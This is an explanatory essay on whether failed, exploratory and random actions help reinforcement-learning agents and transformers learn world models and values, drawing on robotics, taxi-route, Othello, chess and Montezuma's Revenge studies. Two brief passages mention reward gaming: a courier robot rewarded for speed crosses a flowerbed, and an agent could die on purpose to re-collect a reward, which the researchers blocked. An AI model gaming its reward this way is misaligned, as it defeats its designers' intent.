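# Do Failed and Exploratory Actions Help AI Agents Learn World Models and Values?

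## What a poor action can teach

In reinforcement learning, an AI system called an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a language model that operates a web browser. It tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. Imitation learning instead trains the agent to copy expert demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of good actions by a person or a strong system. Demonstrations spare the agent many mistakes, but the agent also misses most of what it would have learned from making them.

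The omission matters if actions that fail, or that an agent takes only to find something out, teach it more about how its environment works and what is worth doing. Control engineers have faced some form of this question since at least 1960, and people who train robots and language models face it now.

### Agents, world models and three kinds of value

Suppose a courier robot carries parcels from a loading bay to an office. Its state $s$ consists of its location, its remaining charge, and whether it holds a parcel. When it takes an action $a$, such as driving forward, it reaches a next state $s'$. This step is called a transition, and its probability is $P(s' \mid s,a)$. After each step the robot receives a numerical reward, which might be 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. It chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, a rule that is usually a neural network.

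Since rewards often come late, an agent that looked only one step ahead would do badly. What it should care about is the expected discounted return:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward that arrives on the tenth step is multiplied by $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The function $V^{\pi}$ is a value function. A related function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

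A world model is what an agent has learned about how its environment responds to actions. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. The broad sense suits the question here because a robot may have learned that a ramp is slippery without having a separate simulator.

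"Value" is easier to misunderstand because it can refer to three things. The value function is an estimate of future reward. Human preferences are what people want, so far as a system can infer it from what they do or say. An agent's own values are what it is disposed to pursue across situations after training. Suppose the courier's reward counts only minutes, and the quickest route crosses a flowerbed. The value function will assign a high value to crossing the flowerbed, even though the gardener would object. Whether the robot keeps taking such shortcuts in a building where nobody rewards speed depends on its own values. A failure could improve the agent's grasp of any one of these without affecting the others.

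### Exploratory, failed and merely suboptimal actions

Exploratory, failed and suboptimal actions are defined differently, though people tend to group them together as bad. An action is exploratory if the agent takes it to gain information, even though another action looks better by current estimates. An action has failed if it did not achieve its intended result. An action is suboptimal if its expected return is lower than that of the best available action, regardless of the agent's intention or the outcome.

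So exploratory, failed and suboptimal actions are not the same thing. A robot that tries an unknown lift to see where it goes, and arrives early, has explored without failing. If a robot takes the best route and a fire drill stops it, it has failed even though its choice was optimal. A robot that takes a needlessly long route but still reaches the office has acted suboptimally and succeeded.

The failures that matter most for learning are those in which the agent does what it thinks best and is wrong. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) bases its method on such failures. Abbeel and Ng worked on autonomous helicopters, where deliberate exploration is risky. Their first crash happened when a human pilot, testing the aircraft's limits, moved the sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Their algorithm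 never explores on purpose. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the algorithm fits a model of the dynamics to the recording, computes the best policy under that model, and runs it on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the data from the unsuccessful run to the training set and repeats the cycle.

After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate along the teacher's path, so it scores the teacher's policy roughly correctly. The algorithm picks a new policy only if the model scores it at least as high. If that policy then performs worse than predicted in reality, the model must be wrong about some of the states the policy visits. The failed run collects data from those states, so nobody has to choose where to explore to correct the model. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of such failures grows at most polynomially with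 the number of states.

Their guarantee, though, is only to match the teacher to within a margin, not to find the best possible policy. If the model wrongly predicts that a side passage is slow, the policy that looks best under the model avoids the passage, so the error remains.

### Two buildings, one set of recordings

Why can't the agent simply watch more good behaviour? Suppose the expert always drives the courier down the main corridor. There is a side passage. In one building the passage loops round and rejoins the corridor a minute later; in another, it ends at an open stairwell. The corridor is the best route in both buildings, so an expert who has studied the floor plans drives identically in both. The probability of any recorded trip $\tau$ is

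$$P(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $\pi_E$ the expert's policy. Every factor is the same in the two buildings, because they differ only at state-action pairs the expert never visits. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore exactly 1 for one trip, and still 1 for a million. Anyone who started out giving the stairwell even odds will finish with even odds. One trip into the passage would settle it.

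If one trusts the expert, avoidance of the passage is evidence that the passage is no better than the corridor. It doesn't show how much worse the passage is, and a learner needs to know that as soon as it skids off course or finds the corridor blocked. With the corridor shut, the robot should take the passage in one building and stay put in the other.

In reinforcement learning, a confusing instance is an alternative world that an agent can hardly distinguish from the reference model by running the optimal policy alone, but in which a different policy is best. *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?* (Radji and Maillard, 2025) measures the distance between the two by the expected log-likelihood ratio of the trajectories that the optimal policy produces. The smallest such distance determines how much evidence an agent must gather before it can safely stop exploring. To test how easily a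 learned model can be confused, Radji and Maillard trained small neural networks on 50,000 random transitions in a U-shaped maze, then searched for the smallest changes to the model that would make an inferior route the better one. The changes they found were mostly at the walls, where they opened a shortcut, and they barely affected predictions over most of the maze. The search took 165 steps to confuse a briefly trained model and 1,506 to confuse the longest-trained one. The experiment covers only one maze and two policies, and search steps are only a proxy for statistical distance, but it illustrates how a model can be wrong in one decisive place and right nearly everywhere else.

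A result from Google DeepMind seems at first to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can recover the transition probabilities of its environment from the answers. For an agent that handles goals of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, and whose chance of success is never below $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable, the recovered probability $\hat p$ of a transition whose true probability is $p$ satisfies

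$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent with $n=51$ reveals its probability to within 0.1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result beyond fully visible environments and deterministic policies. If competence implies a world model, is imitating competent agents enough to learn one?

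The theorem applies to agents that are competent at many goals, including goals that lead down the side passage. An agent that can reach every room on request must have learned where the passage goes. The theorem doesn't apply to a courier that has only ever copied the corridor run. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an optimal agent's goals all end after a single action, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The theorem establishes what a general agent must have learned, but not from what kind of experience. The researchers trained the agents in their own experiment on trajectories from a random policy, in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

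### Coverage

The usual name for what the corridor recordings lack is coverage: how much of the space of states and actions a body of data contains. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on it. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the training data at a given state and action, and $D_\pi(s,a)$ the discounted share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there. The mismatch is

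$$c_\nu^{\pi}=\sup_{s,a}\frac{D_{\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

and it multiplies the model's prediction error in their bound on how badly a policy computed from the model can perform. A policy that spends a tenth of its time in a passage that supplies a thousandth of the data has a mismatch of at least 100. If the data contain no passage at all, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is void. Nor is this merely a worst case on paper. A planner searches for cheap routes, and where data are thin the model may badly underestimate costs, so the planner tends to steer straight into the region the model knows least about.

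In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) tested how the choice of training actions affects a world model. They took an existing simulated robot agent, froze its other parts, and retrained only the component that predicts the next state. They trained three versions on 100,000 interactions each, using data from an expert policy, the same expert with random noise added to every action, or a uniform sweep of the workspace. They then nudged an action and compared the predicted change in outcome with the true change. On this test, the noisy-expert version was about 16% more accurate than the expert version when pushing a cube and about 48% more accurate when inserting a peg, even though the two had about the same ordinary prediction error.

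The uniform sweep came last on both measures because its 100,000 interactions were spread over the whole workspace, with too few near anything relevant. This suggests that more variety is not always better. Gaggar and colleagues tested two tasks in simulation, and they leave open to what extent higher scores on the nudge test translate into better planning.

Video models that learn from successful demonstrations tend to show the task going well whatever action one commands. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*. In the demonstrations, the state nearly determines the action, so the model can predict the next frame without using the action. The conditional mutual information $I(A;S'\mid S)$ is roughly how much the action adds to a forecast of the next state once the current state is known. It is zero if the expert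 always does the same thing in the same state. Bateman and colleagues prove that this quantity limits how much a model of any size can gain from the action on that data.

Human experts always vary their actions a little, and with enough recordings this variation starts to reveal what actions do. But this takes a lot of data. In a simulated manipulation task, 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 additional episodes matched 300,000 expert episodes in how faithfully the predicted gripper followed commands, with about 85 times less data. The researchers' algorithm collected those 500 episodes specifically to expose the effects of actions. Bateman and colleagues doubt that adding failures alone would do as well, since failures may not cover the range between what a weak learner does and what an expert does.

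Random action can also leave rules undiscovered. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), learners had to identify five hidden rules in a simulated world. A learner that only watched a random policy never resolved two of them within the budget, because their effects appeared only at levels of debt that random behaviour rarely reached. A learner that chose its own transitions identified the rules in about 11 steps on average, within a step of a reference policy that knew the answers.

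Good behaviour is still useful training data. Ross and Bagnell's remedy draws half of each new batch from the current policy's attempts, including failed ones, and half from a fixed source such as an expert. On a simulated helicopter, this worked better than fitting a model once, whichever source they used. Abbeel and Ng's method improved and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of fresh expert data after the first round. The analysis in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) finds that an imitator needs to explore when expert trajectories are scarce, and has less need to when they are abundant enough to model every state the expert can reach.

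### The price of finding out

An agent may give up some reward to explore, and a simple example shows what it can gain in return. Door A gives a reward of 5 on every visit. Door B has a 0.3 probability of always giving 10 and otherwise always gives 0, and the agent can't tell which from outside. B's expected reward on a single visit is 3, so A is the better choice. An agent that acts on this estimate will always choose A, which teaches it nothing about B, as in the example of the two buildings.

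Now let there be $n$ visits. Always taking A earns $5n$. Trying B once and then keeping to the better door earns

$$0.3\times 10n+0.7\times\bigl(0+5(n-1)\bigr)=6.5n-3.5$$

Over two visits, trying B first gives an expected total of 9.5, against 10 for not trying it. Over three visits the totals are 16 and 15, and over ten they are 61.5 and 50. Trying B is therefore better from three visits on, even though it fails 70% of the time. If the chance that B is good is $p$ instead of 0.3, the trial is worthwhile once $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, so an agent with a hundred visits ahead should try a door once even if it has only a 1% chance of being good. Heavier discounting makes the trial less worthwhile. With endless visits and a discount factor $\gamma$, trying B is better when $\gamma$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

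This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where exploiting means acting on what one already believes. The value of information is the most that a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Telling the agent at the outset which kind of door B is would raise its expected earnings from $5n$ to $6.5n$, so the information is worth $1.5n$. The agent can get the same knowledge by trying door B, at an expected cost of 3.5, because it has a 70% chance of wasting the visit and forgoing 5. The information has value only because it might change what the agent does next, so what it learns from its last visit is worth nothing.

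The calculation generously assumes that one look reveals everything and that a failed trial uses up only one visit, so it doesn't apply if a door locks behind the visitor. It also covers only two doors. In a large environment, the agent has to choose which of a vast number of unknowns to explore, and designers often add a curiosity reward for finding something new or surprising.

Noisy rewards cause a subtler problem. Suppose B gives a reward of 10 on a random 70% of visits and 0 on the rest, for an average of 7. A learner that tries B once, gets nothing and goes back to A has wrongly concluded that B is worse, and it will never collect the evidence that would correct it. A learner that gets 10 on its first try keeps choosing B, and its estimate falls towards 7. Learners who avoid options that disappointed them therefore correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell and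 March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect and offered it as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Denrell later showed, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, that the bias arises even if the learner only samples the disappointing option less often.

Abbeel and Ng's helicopter method has the same asymmetry. Its failures expose every overly optimistic prediction that the policy acts on. But the policy doesn't visit states where the model's predictions are too pessimistic, so to correct them an agent must sometimes take an action that its model rates as second best.

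### Four uses of a failure

The effect of a recorded failure, whether the agent's own or someone else's, depends on how training uses it. Suppose that of a hundred recorded trips past a junction, eighty take the corridor and arrive, while twenty take a ramp and get stuck.

A world model can use the twenty to predict that taking the ramp leads to getting stuck. That prediction is correct no matter how foolish it was to take the ramp. *RoboScape-R* (2025), which presents a world model for training robots, deliberately generates such data. It plans an optimal trajectory, then shifts the key waypoints and adds perturbations to produce suboptimal ones, so that the model learns more about what actions do.

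The agent can use the same trips to learn a value function that estimates what taking the ramp is worth. This requires slightly more than learning what the ramp does, because the record must include the reward and the agent must attribute each failure to the action that caused it. A trip that ended on the ramp because of a flat battery provides little evidence about ramps. With enough varied trips, such errors average out.

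Training can also directly lower the failed action's probability in the policy. At a junction with two exits, this is as good as being told the answer, but with a thousand possible actions it removes one wrong candidate and leaves 999. It can backfire when a good action fails through bad luck and the agent stops taking it, as in the hot stove effect. On average, though, it moves the policy in the right direction, provided that failures reflect the quality of the action.

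An imitation learner, by contrast, adjusts its policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The best-fitting policy reproduces their frequencies, so it takes the ramp 20% of the time, and on a route with ten such junctions it arrives on about one trip in nine. More recordings of the same kind would improve the world model's prediction and the value estimate, but they would only make the imitation learner's copy more exact. Copying fails here because it treats every recorded action as one to imitate. If each trip is labeled with how it ended, and the policy takes that label as an input, the twenty bad trips become usable again, because setting the label to "arrived" selects the actions that go with arriving.

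## Taxi routes and board games: learning the rules from random or from skilled play

A network that learns to predict the next move in recorded games or journeys is an imitation learner, so records of skilled play should leave gaps in what it learns. But to predict well, it may also have to learn the rules that produced the records. Researchers can test how well it learns them in settings whose rules they know completely, such as a street map or a board game. They train one network on skilled play and another on random legal play, without giving either the rules, and compare what the two have learned.

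### Three sets of routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a sequence of compass directions, and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next direction. They made three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest path between each pickup and drop-off. For the second, called noisy shortest paths, they lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic and recomputed the best route under 50 such traffic patterns. The third contained random walks that started anywhere on the map and turned at random.

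All three transformers score very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predict is legal, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they generate for new pairs of points are valid. The shortest-path model finds the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Legal next moves are weak evidence, though. In one version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

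Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead. Suppose a taxi can reach the corner by the library by going east and then north, or north and then east. The same onward routes are legal either way. In their compression test, they take two routes to the same corner with the same destination and sample 30 continuations from the model after one route. They then check whether the model gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route. If any of the 30 continuations fails this check, the pair fails the test.

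Now compare the library with the bakery, one block east. The taxi can drive north from either corner, but only from the library can it then turn west, because the street beyond the bakery is one-way. The next move alone doesn't separate the two corners, whereas the sequence "north, west" does. For the distinction test, let $B$ be the set of shortest sequences that are legal from one corner and illegal from the other. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be routes to the two corners, and $L_m(s)$ the continuations whose every turn gets more than 1% from the model after route $s$. Then

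$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap(L_m(s_1)\setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

A recall of 1 means that the model accepts each of these sequences at the right corner and rejects it at the wrong one.

The researchers also simulated detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. They then counted the routes that stayed valid.

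| Training routes | Number | Parameters | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid at 1% detours | Valid at 10% | Valid at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model does far better on every measure, though it still fails the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to one in a million raises the random-walk model's compression score to 0.99 but reduces its recall to 0.11, below that of both other models.

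### Was it the randomness?

The random-walk model differed from the shortest-path model in more than the type of route it learned from. It also had about 30 times as many routes and about 17 times as many parameters. But neither size nor the amount of training can explain its lead over the noisy-path model. Those two models are equally large, and the noisy-path model trained on more tokens in total (a token here is roughly one turn). It went through 1.7 billion tokens five times, while the random-walk model went through 4.7 billion once, yet it did about as badly as the shortest-path model.

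The remaining explanation is variety. The random-walk set has three times as many distinct routes as the noisy-path set. Its routes start all over the map instead of where taxis pick people up, and they include turns that no sensible driver would make. Noisy shortest paths contain no such turns, because each is the best route under some pattern of traffic. This may be why noise helped so little here but did help in the robot experiment by Gaggar and colleagues, who added it to the expert's actions. Manhattan is also small enough for wasteful exploration to work, since 4.7 billion turns cover each street nearly half a million times on average.

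The tests also favour the random-walk model, because Vafa and colleagues generated the routes to each test corner as random walks, and only that model of the three was trained on random walks. A shortest-path model might have learned the streets and still fail to track a taxi on a random route.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, avoided this problem by looking inside each network while it processed the kind of route it was trained on. They averaged the network's internal state over many visits to each intersection, then checked whether they could match a new visit to the right average. They could do this with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model, compared with 12.7% in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy-path model. A classifier that Vafa and colleagues trained had identified the current intersection from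 the path models' internal states more than 90% of the time, so those models do contain the information, but it seems much less orderly than in the random-walk model.

The path models did learn the direction of the destination, which is most of what a network needs to copy efficient drivers. When Beckmann and colleagues altered the part of each network that encodes this direction, the taxi followed the new heading to within about 26 degrees in the shortest-path model and 23 in the noisy-path model, compared with 18 in the random-walk model.

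The random-walk model was also better than its mangled map suggested. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside it and traced most of its illegal turns to errors in tracking its position on that map. These errors occurred mainly when a ride was already long but still far from its destination, a situation that almost never appeared in the training data. Continually reinforcing the correct position raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

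The model trained on random walks was also undertrained. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that performance on the random walks hadn't levelled off after one pass through the data. After six passes, their standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression and kept 85% of routes valid at 75% detours. A transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state reached 0.71 and 95%. The original scores therefore understate how much a transformer can learn from random walks.

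### Othello

An earlier study of the board game Othello found a similar result. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT separately on two sets of games. One contained about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which they held back for testing, and the other contained 20 million random legal games. The network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time after training on championship games and 0.01% of the time after training on random games.

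Li and colleagues removed from the training data every random game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network wasn't just memorizing games.

Vafa and colleagues evaluated both networks with tests they had designed. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours on a tenth of moves, the championship network completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the random-game network.

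But the random set was more than a hundred times larger. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of network on different numbers of games. With 20,000 training games, all seven made fewer illegal moves when the games came from championships than when they were random. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the rates were 17.7% and 26.8%. Training on the full championship set also gave better results than training on 2 million random games, and random games gave better results only when all 20 million were used.

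Yuan and Søgaard seem to have tested each network on games of its own kind, which makes the task easier for the championship networks. In a position that experts often reach, a network can make a legal move just by picking a popular reply. The result therefore shows that skilled games are an efficient way to learn legal play in familiar positions. It doesn't show how the same networks would handle detours, and the championship network that did badly on detours had far fewer games to learn from than the network it was compared with. Neither experiment uses unfamiliar positions to compare networks trained on equal numbers of games.

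### Illegal, or merely bad?

Skilled records have a more basic limitation. Like any imitation learner, the network reproduces the frequencies in its records. If the players choose uniformly among the legal moves $W(s)$ in position $s$, the ideal network gives move $a$ the probability

$$M(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}1/|W(s)| & \text{if } a \text{ is legal}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is illegal}\end{cases}$$

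If chess moves are chosen at random, the ideal prediction in a position with 30 legal moves gives each of them a probability of about 3.3% and every other move zero, so the probabilities show which moves are legal. If strong players choose the moves, giving away the queen for nothing has an ideal probability of zero because they never do it, even though it is legal. Moving a rook diagonally, which is illegal, also gets zero. In that position, the training target doesn't distinguish illegal moves from very bad legal ones.

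Li and colleagues found signs of this difference inside Othello-GPT. They altered each network's internal record of one square at a time and measured the effect on its chosen move. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that affected the move were those that made it legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares affected it too, as expected if the network had learned strategy along with the rules.

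A model trained on shortest paths through Manhattan gives almost no probability to a needless loop round the block, and the distinction test counts this as marking the loop illegal. Some of the model's low recall therefore reflects its training on short routes rather than errors about which turns are legal. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because that test only requires the model's preferred turn to be legal.

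None of these training sets contains a failed action. Random legal games show only which moves are allowed, so the network has to infer which moves are forbidden from never seeing them, and that takes many games. A player who tries to move a rook diagonally learns that the move is illegal as soon as the opponent objects. If the player instead sacrifices a queen and loses the game ten moves later, they learn that the sacrifice is legal but bad.

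### Chess against a random opponent

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, dropped the probability threshold. They call a model sound if its decoding policy, such as always taking the most probable move, gives a legal move after every legal sequence. They search for counterexamples by playing against the model. They trained 24 transformers of the same size, using six sets of chess games and four training methods. Three sets contained random games. The other three were 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each model played 1,000 games starting from openings in its own training data.

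With ordinary next-move training, the model trained on 10 million random games broke the rules in 67% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. The model trained on 16 million human games did so in 11%. The number of games doesn't explain this, since the model trained on just 8 million Stockfish games broke the rules in 15%. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a different transformer design, the rates for the models trained on random and human games were 70% and 23%.

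None of the 24 models was sound. The strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the most probability to an illegal reply. It got an illegal move from the model trained on 10 million random games in 97% of games, and from the model trained on human games in a little under 40%.

The human-trained model does well partly because the positions are familiar. Its failure rate against the random opponent rose from 11% to 24% after 20 random opening moves, to 36% after 40, and to 50% after 60. With 60 random opening moves, the strongest opponent succeeded in 86% of games. Balogh and Jelasity think that the model's moves lead games back towards positions like those in its training data, where it can produce a good and therefore legal reply.

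The model trained on random games also played longer games against the random opponent, averaging about 107 moves after the opening, compared with 50 for the human-trained model, which presumably wins quickly. It failed about six times per thousand moves and the human-trained model about twice, so the sixfold difference per game is only threefold per move. Many of the models also became suddenly unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data, and its longer games were more likely to reach that point.

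Moreover, "breaking the rules" includes wrongly declaring the game over. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, the model trained on random games made an illegal move in 9% of games and the human-trained model in 5%, or roughly one per thousand moves for each. However, the breakdown covers only 26 percentage points of the random-game model's 67% failure rate, so it is inconclusive. Comparing the models trained on 500,000 games each is fairer. Against the random opponent, the model trained on high-quality human games failed in 82% of games, or about 13 times per thousand moves, and the model trained on random games failed in 95%, or about 12 times per thousand moves.

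Another of Balogh and Jelasity's training methods directly addresses the confusion between illegal and bad moves. The network's target is the full set of legal moves in each position, instead of the move the player chose. With the Lichess games, this raised the share of legal moves in unseen games from 99.85% to 99.98%, and the moves to which the network gave at least 1% probability matched the legal ones more closely. So positions from human games can teach the rules well if the target includes the moves that nobody played. But the network no longer learned which moves were good. Its games ran long, and it failed in 91% of them against the random opponent. An agent without a rulebook can only get the full set of legal moves by trying them.

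### What random play still teaches better

The evidence for random play is strongest in Manhattan, where training on random routes beat training on noisy shortest paths with a network of the same size and less total training. Random play also did better in Othello, but with vastly more training games, and the chess results are more even. Random play does seem to teach a network more about what is allowed, especially in situations skilled players don't reach. But the chess results contradict the broader claim that it makes a network less likely to break the rules.

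Skilled records do badly for streets but tolerably for chess, probably because the rules of chess repeat. A bishop moves diagonally from every square, and a bishop move that would be a blunder in one game is the best move in another, so a large collection of skilled games shows the whole rule. A street exists in only one place. If no efficient route uses it, the other streets give little information about where it leads, just as the corridor recordings contained no information about the side passage.

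Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how far rules can carry over to unseen situations. They trained chess models on games without any checks, which are attacks on the king that the player must answer at once. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as models with normal training (68% to 71%).

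They were worse at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal built pairs of positions in which one of two moves is legal in the first position and only the other is legal in the second. The models preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% to 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models with normal training. A model that ignored the board would have scored zero, so these models had learned much of a rule that was never applied in their training data.

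They also trained models on games that contained checks, but without any training signal on the replies. One of these models still put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. Once the signal was restored, such models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or at most 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. If this carries over to agents that act, an agent that has learned most of its world from records of skilled behavior may need only a little experience of its own to learn a missing part, provided it visits that part.

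## Montezuma's Revenge and rewards for curiosity

An agent without recordings to learn from must produce its own experience. If rewards are rare, random trial and error may never find one, leaving the agent nothing to base a value function on. Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of this problem. In this 1984 Atari 2600 game, the player steers an explorer through a pyramid full of traps. Researchers tried to beat it by adding an intrinsic reward, which an agent computes from its own learning, for example from how new or surprising a screen is.

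### Why random moves failed

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and the first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the character must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. The character dies in most early attempts. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play dozens of other Atari games, scored 0 on this one after 200 million frames.

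DQN explored with a rule called ε-greedy, which usually chose the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, chose one at random. If reaching the key took ten choices and a random move got each one right a third of the time, only about one random attempt in 59,000 would succeed. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the real game, an agent that moves at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

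The agent learns almost nothing about value from its failures along the way. Losing a life doesn't lower the score, so jumping into a skull and standing still both earn 0. A world model could learn from these deaths that skulls kill, but an agent that learns only from the score can't tell the two actions apart.

### Rewarding novelty

A bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it finds the first key. The agent trains on the sum

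$$r_t=r^{\text{ext}}_t+\beta\,r^{\text{int}}_t$$

where $r^{\text{ext}}$ is the game's own reward, $r^{\text{int}}$ the bonus and $\beta$ its weight. In a small world, the agent can count its visits $n(s)$ to each state and receive a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. That is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. In the earlier example of two doors, where the untried door looked worse by 2, any extra bonus above 2 for trying it would have sent the agent through.

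Plain counting breaks down in a video game because most screens differ from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so nearly everything counts as new. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues got round this with pseudo-counts. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability $\rho(s)$, based on the screens so far. Training on the same screen once more raises the probability to $\rho'(s)$, and the more familiar the screen already is, the smaller the rise. The pseudo-count is the number of earlier visits that would account for the rise:

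$$\hat N(s)=\frac{\rho(s)\,\bigl(1-\rho'(s)\bigr)}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}$$

Suppose the model assigns a game screen a probability of 2%. If seeing the screen once more raises that probability to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9 and the bonus is about 0.72. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is about 0.07. With this bonus, DQN explored 15 rooms and reached a best score of 6,600.

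### Rewarding surprise

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should be curious about whatever its world model gets wrong. The reward is the size of the model's prediction error, $\lVert\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert$, where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state and $s_{t+1}$ is the actual one. Once the model has learned what an action does, repeating the action earns no reward, so the agent tries something else.

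On a screen, much of the error may concern things that don't matter to the agent, such as drifting clouds. Deepak Pathak and colleagues dealt with this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) by measuring the error on learned features $\phi(s)$ instead of pixels. They trained a network to work out, from the features of two successive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. This encourages the features to keep what the agent's actions affect and to drop the rest. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the bonus:

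$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, stopped predicting the future altogether. Their method, random network distillation (RND), gives the current screen to two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into a fixed but meaningless list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ trains on the agent's screens to reproduce that list. The bonus is

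$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\lVert\hat f(s_t)-f(s_t)\rVert^2$$

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs similar to those they were trained on, so the bonus is high on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of it.

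If future bonuses stop counting at "game over", an agent may become too cautious, because dying in a dangerous jump would lose it all the bonuses for what it might still discover. A human player would lose only the time it takes to play back to that point. Burda and colleagues therefore let the bonuses count across games, and the agents found more rooms. They kept the game's own rewards separate for each game, since otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again.

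Burda and colleagues' agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a curiosity bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. In one run of a longer experiment, the agent visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500 points. When they changed the bonus to the error in predicting the next screen's features, the average fell to 400.

### The noisy TV

The experiment used a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen, so an agent at the edge of a room can't know whether its next step will take it through. The agent that earned rewards for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never reliably predict when it would cross. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which such an agent finds a television showing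 static and never leaves it.

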